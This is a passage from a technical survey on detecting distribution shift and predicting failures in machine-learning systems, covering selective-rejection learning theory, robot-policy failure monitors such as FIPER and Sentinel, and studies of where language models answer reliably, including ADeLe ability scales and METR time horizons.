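2. It looks for a rival classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

Suppose a part is defective if it got hotter than some unknown temperature. All the training parts below 40 °C were sound, all those above 60 °C were defective, and none fell in between, so the classifier h sets the limit at 50 °C. Of 1,000 test parts, 100 reached between 40 and 50 °C and 200 reached between 50 and 60 °C. A classifier with its limit at 60 °C also fits the training data but disagrees with h on the 200, so Rejectron rejects them. It then rejects the other 100 because a classifier with its limit at 40 °C disagrees with h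 on those. Every limit that fits the training data gives the same answers for the remaining 700 parts.

The true rule is always one of the possible rivals, so when Rejectron stops, h disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. The algorithm also rejects few familiar inputs, because h and all the rivals agree on the whole training set.

In the weld example, Rejectron would reject the aluminium welds in both worlds if rival classifiers could label them "defective" while still fitting the steel data. It would then avoid errors in the second world but also discard correct answers in the first.

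### Assumptions and the amount of data

Rejectron's guarantee assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same and that the true rule belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension d. With n labelled examples and n unlabelled test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues calculate

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner rejects at most a share ε* of familiar inputs, and it accepts and gets wrong at most 2ε* of test inputs. If d is 10 and δ is 0.01, 100,000 examples of each kind guarantee only that rejections stay below about 10% and errors below about 20%. Ten million of each lower these limits to about 1.2% and 2.3%. A particular problem may need far less data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the limit cannot shrink faster than √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples.

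Imperfect labels also limit these guarantees. If even the best rule in the class disagrees with 2% of the labels, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and rejection rate will both stay below 5%.

Taken together, the test inputs can also reveal patterns that no single input shows. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then built a test set in which half the images were slight variations on a few misclassified letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without seeing test inputs, failed on these repeated errors. They also tested a simplified version of their own method, which trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejected those that clearly came from the test set. This version had both low error and low rejection rates on this test set and on one that mixed in capital letters.

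### Refusing a whole test set

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. As far as anyone knows, finding that classifier is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes of classifiers.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid the subroutine by letting the learner reject a whole test set. With high probability, the learner must meet two conditions. If it accepts the set, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution, and if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept. The learner may still reject a test set that has changed only in harmless ways.

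One method compares averages.

1. It multiplies together up to k of an input's coordinates, with repeats allowed, and averages each product over the test inputs.
2. It refuses the test set if any average is too far from its value under the training distribution.
3. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer.

The method requires the true rule to lie between two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. Their squared difference is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, the two are close together on the test inputs as well, and the low training error extends to those inputs.

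The amount of computation grows quickly with k. An input with 100 coordinates has about 5,000 such averages for k = 2 and 4.6 million for k = 4. Klivans and colleagues make no assumption about the test distribution, but they require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution. Testable learning is much harder than ordinary learning for some rules, such as monotone rules, in which raising a coordinate never changes the answer from yes to no. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, known methods for ordinary learning of monotone rules with d coordinates take 2^√d steps, whereas testable learning needs at least 2^d. With 100 coordinates, that is roughly a thousand steps compared with 10^30.

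### Extensions since 2025

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends testable learning to neural networks with a fixed number of layers. For networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, the computing time grows only polynomially. The training inputs must be bounded, and polynomials of them must rarely take extreme values.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, speed up PQ-learning for several simple classes. Their algorithm repeatedly finds a pattern that is much more common among the test inputs than in training, and rejects every input that shows it. For rules that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold, this reduces the computing time from exponential to polynomial in the number of inputs. They too assume a training distribution of a known form. (The "Chow parameters" in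 their method are a set of averages, unrelated to the rejection rule.)

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, refusing a whole test set is computationally equivalent to choosing which inputs to refuse, although refusing the whole set might seem easier. A learner that refuses a set of m inputs has distinguished it from training data. Replacing the test inputs with training inputs one at a time must noticeably change the chance of refusal at some point, so a single input carries a little information. The proof combines many of these weak signals into a rule for single inputs.

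The equivalence also means that refusing whole sets is believed to be intractable without assumptions, even for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. The paper shows that a learner can avoid this difficulty for halfspaces by asking for the correct labels of points it chooses itself, before seeing any test inputs. Developers can provide such labels if they have a reference like the ACAS Xu table, but not if they have only a fixed set of photographs.

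### The Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents the Detectron, a practical test based on the idea of rival classifiers. The test takes a deployed classifier and a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs.

1. It trains a rival to fit the training data but disagree with the deployed classifier on the batch. Disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than getting one more training example right.
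2. It sets aside the inputs on which the two disagree and trains another rival on the rest, up to five in total.
3. It repeats the procedure on 100 batches of familiar inputs that the classifier has not seen.
4. It raises an alarm if the rivals disagree on a larger share of the new batch than they did on 95% of the familiar batches.

If the training data determine the right answers for the new batch, a rival classifier can't disagree much on that batch without getting worse at the original task. A second version of the test measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are.

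The table shows how often the second version detected a real shift, followed by the best result from seven other methods. All were set to a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Source of the shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs | 35% / 33% | 56% / 52% | 92% / 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% / 42% | 100% / 62% | 100% / 89% |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 45% / 15% | 88% / 51% | 100% / 98% |

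The Detectron's advantage is largest on the small medical batches and within the margin of error on batches of 10 or 20 photographs. The classifiers lost accuracy under all three shifts, so these results don't measure how often the test would flag a harmless change. A hospital that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year even with no shift.

The test requires training many models, although developers can train those for the 100 familiar batches in advance. It may also miss a harmful shift if the type of model is too simple for any rival to produce the alternative answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, another monitor based on disagreement, which needs no training data once it is in use. Its detection rates varied more between runs, so it needs more careful tuning.

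### From a batch to a single input

A hospital can collect 50 slides before deciding whether to withdraw a model, but a car or a landing aircraft has to use its current input to decide whether to hand over control. Accuracy estimates, testable learning and the Detectron all evaluate batches of data, so they can show that a model needs retraining but not which output to reject.

PQ-learning produces a rule for single inputs, but the learner first needs a batch of inputs from the new conditions. The first aircraft to encounter an unfamiliar kind of fog will land before anyone has collected that batch.

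The guarantee is also an average over the test distribution. If the limit on accepted errors is 1% and 1% of landings take place in fog, the system could accept a wrong answer on every foggy landing and still meet the limit. The limit is a share of all test inputs, including rejected ones, so if the system accepts only 5% of its inputs, one in five accepted answers could be wrong. Chow's rule requires the probability of error on each input, which PQ-learning does not provide.

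*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a handover by extending PQ-learning to a policy, a rule that chooses one action after another. The learner receives an expert's demonstrations from the training environment, but from the test environment it receives only the situations the same expert passed through, without the actions. The policy must stop only rarely in the training environment, and in the test environment it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

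Their algorithm collects the policies that fit the demonstrations, runs one of them, and uses a few others as validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently. A few validators are enough because of a symmetry argument. Suppose someone draws 99 validators and one extra policy at random from the same collection. The chance that the extra policy disagrees with the running policy before any validator does is at most 1%. A game-theoretic argument extends this to the expert's policy, whichever one it is, so the algorithm usually stops before its actions depart from the expert's.

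Judging every step separately would require much more data. Over 100 steps, the bound for that approach is 10,000 times as high as for a single step. The bound for the validators doesn't grow with the number of steps if the total cost of a run stays limited.

The guarantee still depends on recordings of the expert in the new environment. It also counts only the loss incurred before the policy stops, so it assigns no loss to stopping. Yet stopping was the failure when Waymo cars waited in San Francisco's intersections during the power cut.

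## Robot policies that are monitored for coming failure

A robot policy is a model that repeatedly turns camera images and the robot's own position into movements until a task ends. Researchers train many policies to imitate recordings of people operating the robot. As with the aircraft that TaxiNet steers, each movement affects the model's next inputs. One poor movement can therefore lead to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the next movement is likely to be worse. Failure can develop over many such steps, and an alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to stop the arm or call a person.

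*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that predicts when a robot policy is about to fail. FIPER learns only from successful attempts at a task, because staging failures could damage the robot and nobody can collect examples of every way to fail. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations no longer resemble those from successful attempts and, at the same time, the policy's planned movements become unusually uncertain.

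### Novelty inside the policy

The policy's encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers (64 to 512 in these experiments). FIPER checks these numbers for novelty instead of the pixels, because the encoder has learned to leave out details that don't matter for the task. A version that used the raw images performed significantly worse.

The technique, random network distillation, has three steps.

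1. The researchers create a network with random weights that never change. It turns the encoder's numbers into an arbitrary output.
2. They train a second network to reproduce this output on observations from successful runs.
3. In use, the novelty score is the distance between the two outputs.

The two outputs are close on observations like those in successful runs. The second network was not trained to match the first on other observations, so the outputs usually diverge there. A policy can often recover from a brief unfamiliar view, so FIPER adds up the scores over a window of recent steps. When the researchers used only the current step, the monitor raised an alarm on most successful runs.

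### Uncertainty in the planned movements

These policies plan several movements at a time, carry out the first few, then take new images and plan again. They generate each plan partly at random, so the same images can lead to different plans. FIPER generates between 30 and 256 plans at each step, depending on the task, and measures how much the plans differ.

The variance of the plans would be a misleading measure. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, half the plans may go left and half right. The variance is then high, although each plan is a good one. FIPER instead divides the space around the gripper into cells and computes the entropy of the planned positions:

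E = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of plans that put the gripper in a given cell at a given moment. If 16 of 32 plans put it in one cell on the left and the other 16 put it in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 plans are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the entropy is 3 bits, even though the variance may be lower. FIPER sums the entropy over all the moments in the plan, then over a window of recent steps.

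Either sign can appear in a successful run. The policy may cope with an unfamiliar object, and its plans may vary because people demonstrated the task in different ways. Römer and colleagues therefore require both scores to exceed their thresholds before the monitor predicts failure.

### Thresholds from successful runs

FIPER's thresholds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a set of past scores into a limit on false alarms. In its simplest form, the researchers record the highest score in each of M successful runs and sort these values. For a false-alarm limit δ, the threshold is the value at position

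k = (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

With 50 runs and a limit of 10%, k is 46. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to have any of the 51 possible ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5/51 chance, or 9.8%. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, so it can't raise false alarms more often than either score would alone.

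The number of runs determines how strict the limit can be. With ten runs, the lowest possible limit is 1/11, or about 9%. A stricter limit would require an infinite threshold, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. Römer and colleagues used only ten runs for each of their two real-world tasks, but averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%, most of which ten runs can't guarantee.

Their best results also come from a threshold that the guarantee doesn't cover. This threshold varies over time and is based on the scores of successful runs at the same step. It makes the monitor faster, but gives each run many chances to cross the threshold. If a successful run had an independent 5% chance of crossing it at each of 50 steps, it would set off a false alarm 92% of the time. Scores at neighbouring steps are related, so the real figure is lower, but the limit on false alarms no longer holds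 for the whole run.

### Results on five tasks

In simulation, the policies had to sort blocks, stack blocks and push a T-shaped object into place. On real robots, they had to fold a rope into a pretzel and push a chair under a table. To cause more failures, Römer and colleagues changed the objects' sizes or starting positions. They also twisted the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The images don't show this change until the robot has laid down one end and the rope springs back.

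The table gives averages over the five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of two scores, the share of failed runs and the share of successful runs that a monitor judges correctly. Alarm time is the time at which the monitor correctly flags a failure, as a share of the longest permitted run time.

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of familiar observations | 99% | 76% | 0.61 | 9% |
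| FAIL-Detect's novelty score | 55% | 16% | 0.69 | 35% |
| Novelty of the planned movements | 43% | 20% | 0.62 | 34% |
| STAC, which compares successive plans | 52% | 17% | 0.68 | 42% |
| FIPER, novelty alone | 89% | 55% | 0.67 | 18% |
| FIPER, entropy alone | 92% | 44% | 0.74 | 25% |
| FIPER, both | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 30% |

FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) fits a model to the observations from successful runs and measures how unlikely a new observation is under that model. It misses almost half of the failures but raises less than half as many false alarms as FIPER. When FIPER uses a threshold that its guarantee does cover, its false-alarm rate falls to 16%, but its recall falls to 72% and its alarms come 47% of the way through the permitted time. Even 16% is above the intended limit of 1% to 10%, because the guarantee applies only to the conditions of the calibration runs and the tests included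 altered objects.

Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, which probably inflates all the methods' results somewhat. They acknowledge that an accuracy of 78% may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are expensive. The alarm time also doesn't show whether the warning came before the robot's mistake. For example, an alarm at 30% of the permitted time is too late if the robot dropped the block at 20%.

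### Erratic movement and steady failure

FIPER can miss failures in which the policy is confident in a wrong action, such as placing an object in the wrong spot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which uses separate detectors for erratic movement and for steady movement that doesn't complete the task.

The first detector, STAC, uses the overlap between successive plans. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans 16 more. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments. STAC generates many versions of both plans and scores how much their distributions differ where they overlap. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right will have a high score. STAC adds up these scores from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the sum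 exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

The second detector sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The prompt describes the task and gives the time elapsed and the time allowed, and the model judges whether the robot is failing. In Agia's experiments, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer. He considers this acceptable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one that is about to hit something. GPT-4o needed the video, because it judged every successful run of a box-closing task to be a failure when it received only a single image.

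Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its detectors does, whereas FIPER requires both of its signs. Each rule suits its monitor because Sentinel's detectors look for different failures, while FIPER's two scores are imperfect signs of the same failure. On tests where robots mostly failed steadily, STAC alone caught 44% of the failures. Sentinel caught 93%, but its false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. In 20 runs of the chair task, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm.

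Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on the task with the T-shaped object. Römer and colleagues obtained 71% on his recorded runs of the same task. One difference is that they added up STAC's scores over the last 15 steps instead of the whole run. Successful runs end early, while failed ones often continue until time runs out, so a running total can exceed the threshold simply because the run is long. If a successful run typically lasts 30 steps and scores about 1 at each, a threshold of 35 will catch any run still going at step 36, even if its movements are no more erratic than usual. Summing over the whole run therefore improves accuracy, but the alarm comes late. Agia says that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

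STAC can also raise a false alarm when a robot chooses between two workable routes. Before the robot commits to one side of an obstacle, half its plans may go left and half right. A moment later all of them may go right, so the two distributions of plans differ greatly.

### Falling behind schedule

Progress probes use a simpler sign of trouble, the robot's estimated progress through its task. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested them on π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a policy that follows written instructions). The probe is a weighted sum of the policy's internal values, fitted to successful runs to estimate the share of the task that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

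The monitor compares this estimate with the share that should remain by then:

score at step t = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is the difference, 0.3. Once a run exceeds the average length, the expected remaining share becomes negative, so the score keeps rising even if the estimate stays the same. The score therefore depends partly on elapsed time, and the monitor may reject a slow but successful robot.

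Bhardwaj and colleagues define their measures as follows, where H is the longest permitted run.

- The detection time T is the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold. It is infinite if the score never does.
- The false-positive rate is the probability that T ≤ H, given that the run succeeds.
- The mean detection time is the average of T over failed runs in which T ≤ H.

Because the third measure leaves out missed failures, it can make a worse monitor look better. Suppose one monitor catches only ten of 100 failures, all at 20% of the run. Another catches the same ten just as early and 60 more at 60% of the run. The second is clearly better, but its mean detection time is 54% of the run, compared with 20% for the first. The researchers' stated goal is to reduce false alarms and detection time. It doesn't include reducing missed failures, although they do report how many failures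 each monitor catches.

They compared the probe with SAFE, a 2025 monitor by Gu and colleagues, which trains a small network on the policy's internal values from both successful and failed runs. In simulation, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe caught 19% of failures by the middle of the run and 64% by the end. The version of SAFE that takes earlier steps into account caught 37% and 72%. The probe needs no failed runs to train on, and it takes 0.026 milliseconds per step, compared with about half a second for a large vision-language model.

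Bhardwaj and colleagues report that, on a real robot arm, the probe's average AUROC for telling failed moments from normal ones was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. However, the unweighted averages of their figures for the six tasks are 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, so the ranking depends on how one weights the tasks. The probe did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans, with an AUROC of 0.26. A few spilled beans hardly change the image, and the researchers suggest that they may also change the policy's internal values too little for the probe to detect.

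### Alarms before the mistake

To measure whether an alarm comes in time, someone has to mark when each failure begins. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) mark the first moment at which the robot stops making meaningful progress. They point out that SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the normal movements at the start, so its alarms can come too early or too late. Because marking runs step by step is slow, their method first learns from signs that can be detected automatically, such as frozen movements or inconsistent plans, and people then mark only the runs on which it is least certain.

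Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train their monitor, VLA-TuG, on the steps before a failure and leave out the steps after it. They reason that the later steps would teach it to recognize a run that has already failed instead of one that is about to fail. This improved their measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative on tasks absent from its training. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, look further ahead by predicting the consequences of the policy's proposed movements before the robot carries them out.

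VLA-TuG also sets a limit on missed failures, which calibration on successful runs alone can't provide. Two robots could have identical scores on their successful runs even if only one scores higher than usual before it fails. The successful runs would give both robots the same threshold, which would catch that robot's failures but miss the other's. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore calibrate on failed runs too. They look for thresholds that, with high probability, keep false alarms below one chosen rate and the share of failures caught in time above another.

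Both limits held in every test where the method found such a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of tests for other monitors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of tests, although for other monitors it held in at most 21%. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this weakness by training and calibrating on deliberately altered conditions.

If failures are rare, most alarms can be false even when both limits hold, so Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate a limit on the probability that an alarm is correct. They count an alarm as early even if it comes at the moment of the mistake, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that anyone has time to act.

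### Novelty as evidence of failure

FIPER and FAIL-Detect both treat novelty as evidence of failure, but they measure it against the policy's successful runs, whereas an ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) detector uses the training data. A high score therefore means that the robot has left the situations in which the policy is known to have worked, which is closer to leaving its competence region. For this reason, the two methods conflict less than they seem to with the argument of Guérin and colleagues that a monitor should look for errors. Failure can also cause novelty, since a robot that drops a block soon sees a scene that no successful run contains, whereas misclassifying a photograph does not change the photograph.

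Novelty in the robot's surroundings still predicts failure poorly. Römer and colleagues report success rates for usual and altered set-ups, so one can calculate how well a perfect detector of altered set-ups would have predicted failure.

| Simulated task | Success, usual set-up | Success, altered set-up | Balanced accuracy, perfect detector of altered set-ups | Balanced accuracy, FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
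| Sorting | 89% | 57% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 60% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pushing the T-shaped object | 40% | 29% | 0.56 | 0.71 |

A detector that perfectly separated familiar observations from unfamiliar ones would miss every failure in the usual set-up and reject every success in the altered one. Agia found an example of the second problem when he changed the size of the boxes in the box-closing task. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three detectors that measured similarity to familiar observations rejected all of these successes, while STAC accepted 93% of them.

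Novelty scores also depend on how varied the successful runs are. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the monitors on three simulated tasks and tested them on three others, the AUROC of FIPER's novelty score fell from 0.87 to 0.66, and that of FAIL-Detect's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. The progress probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.90, and that of FIPER's entropy score rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The policy had apparently been trained on all six tasks, so the three test tasks were new only to the monitors.

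In FIPER, novelty mainly cancels false alarms from the entropy score. Adding it reduces the false-alarm rate from 44% to 35% without lowering recall. Nearly all the improvement comes from the two real-world tasks, which had 20 test runs each. On the three simulated tasks, which had 1,500 runs in total, adding novelty raised balanced accuracy by at most 0.01. These results support using novelty as one input to a failure detector, as Guérin and colleagues allow, but give little reason to rely on novelty alone.

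## Language models and the search for a region of reliable use

A general-purpose language model, such as those behind chatbots, answers written requests on almost any subject. Its developers can't give it an operational design domain (ODD) as narrow as that of a take-off function. The training data don't mark a boundary either, because they cover an enormous range of text and developers publish little about them.

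Task difficulty is another possible boundary for the region of reliable use. Researchers can now rate difficulty well enough to predict many failures. But models' success rates decline gradually as tasks get harder, and models also fail at some easy tasks, so people can't rely on a model below a certain level of difficulty and check its work only above that level.

### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a level of question difficulty at which language models could be used safely. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical jobs such as rearranging an agenda.

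For most kinds of question, the researchers found a measurable property that matched people's expectations of difficulty, such as the number of letters in an anagram. For science they used human ratings. They converted each measure into the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18, "ngiotuq" 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" 97. (The answers are "fee", "quoting" and "acknowledgements".)

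As expected, models did worse on harder questions, but almost none had a difficulty level at which errors were rare. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions.

A model can also protect its users by declining to answer, much as a monitor rejects an output. Early models often produced output that did not answer the question. Versions trained to follow instructions answered far more often, but many of the additional answers were wrong. GPT-4 rarely declined, and across the models, refusals did not become reliably more common as questions got harder.

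In a second study, participants judged whether the models' answers were right and often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks where the models made few errors and participants judged reliably, probably because anyone can verify those answers. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have caught more errors.

The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before they answer. A model that passes a sum to a calculator should make fewer mistakes in addition. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that such failures still occurred in 2024, but not how often.

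### The jagged frontier

People's sense of difficulty can also mislead them about which tasks a model will get wrong. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026.

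One assignment was to develop a product and plan its launch. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the top half.

The other assignment was a brand strategy case. Getting the right answer required combining a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clues.

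| Group | Correct answers in the brand strategy case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompts | 60% |

The two groups with GPT-4 did about 19 percentage points worse on average. The introduction to prompts did not help the group that received it recognize the error, and that group did worst.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between such tasks a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on opposite sides of it. Even consultants doing work close to their daily jobs had no obvious sign of which side a task was on. However, a single task outside the frontier is not enough to map it. A newer model might well find the clues in the interviews, but its users would have to learn where its own frontier lay.

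### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A frontier that looks jagged on one scale of difficulty may look smoother if each ability has its own scale. Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study, also worked on ADeLe, a method based on this idea. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate every question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more.

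- Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding what other people believe.
- Five cover knowledge, for example of the natural sciences or of everyday life.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is, and how long a competent person would need for it.

For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

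The scale for length separates long questions from demanding ones. Ten simple additions require no more mathematical ability than one. But if the answer is marked correct only when all ten sums are right, a model that gets each sum right 98% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only 82% of the time.

The researchers had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on. The researchers then tested 15 language models on all the questions.

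To measure a model's ability on one scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (demand − ability)))

The ability is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the ability in natural science is 4.3. If k were 1, the model would succeed on 33% of questions at level 5, 79% at level 3 and 91% at level 2. A success rate of 99% would require a demand of about −0.3, which is below the bottom of the scale, so the model would fail on more than 1% of questions at every level.

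A model's ability, unlike its average score, does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40% but leave the model's ability at 4.3.

The selection doesn't completely isolate an ability. A level-4 science question can also require level-4 reasoning, so the model may fail for lack of reasoning rather than knowledge.

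A model's scores on 18 abilities form its ability profile, and a question's ratings on the same abilities form its demand profile. If a model scores 2 on reasoning and a question requires 4, comparing the profiles predicts failure and suggests that weak reasoning is the cause. The profiles also show that knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size, while newer models trained to reason step by step do better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other people's beliefs.

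### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each language model, using the 19 numbers for each question and the model's results. They compared this approach with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a small language model trained further for this purpose, and the other used numerical summaries of the words. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting success, weighted toward the more accurate language models.

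| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Further-trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summaries of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separate successes from failures no better than the trained language model does. But the predictor that uses the ratings takes four seconds to train instead of 300 hours, and its probabilities are more accurate, differing from the observed success rates by an average of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the trained language model. On unfamiliar material, the ratings also separate successes from failures better than the other predictors do, because those predictors rely more on features of the text that no longer indicate success. The ratings-based probabilities were off by an average of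 3.7 points on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 12.1 for the trained language model.

Developers could use these probabilities with Chow's rule and have the system decline a question if success is too unlikely. The system would decide before answering, which could save the time and computation of an attempt. But the error of 3.7 points is an average, and the error could be larger on particular kinds of question.

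A good AUROC also doesn't imply that any group of questions is safe. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model is right on 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Difficulty then predicts success with an AUROC of 0.88, but the model still gets one in 20 easy questions wrong.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the 2026 *Nature* version of the study, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure is probably an AUROC too, not the share of correct predictions. In the 2025 preprint, the AUROC is 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama on new questions from familiar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it falls to 0.83 and 0.82.

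Prediction was worse for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, which had the highest overall accuracy at 84%, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge strong models. Today's models are stronger, so the original questions are probably even less useful for finding where they fail. The researchers propose a second set of scales for questions now rated 5 or more.

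Prediction may also not require all 18 scales. The researchers found that the six most useful ones predicted success almost as well. In a 2026 article, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that the initial choice of scales matters little if researchers then test which ones are useful for a particular model. The scales may therefore be convenient coordinates rather than a list of models' separate abilities.

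The evidence for these predictions comes from the method's own developers. *Scales++* (2025), by another group, reuses the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions. Others therefore find the ratings useful, but the paper does not independently check the predictions. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version.

### Longer tasks and falling success rates

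METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty solely by the time a human expert needs for it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records their times, then runs each model six times on every task.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" fits a logistic curve to a model's results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. Task length is the time people take to complete the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

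The 50% horizon has grown quickly. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In May 2026, METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same model's 80% horizon was only about 3 hours, so a user who wanted that success rate would have to choose tasks about a fifth as long.

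If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, these two points determine the whole curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 16)^0.83)

Here t is the task length in hours. The curve can be extended to higher success rates, although METR does not report them.

| Success rate | Task length on this curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

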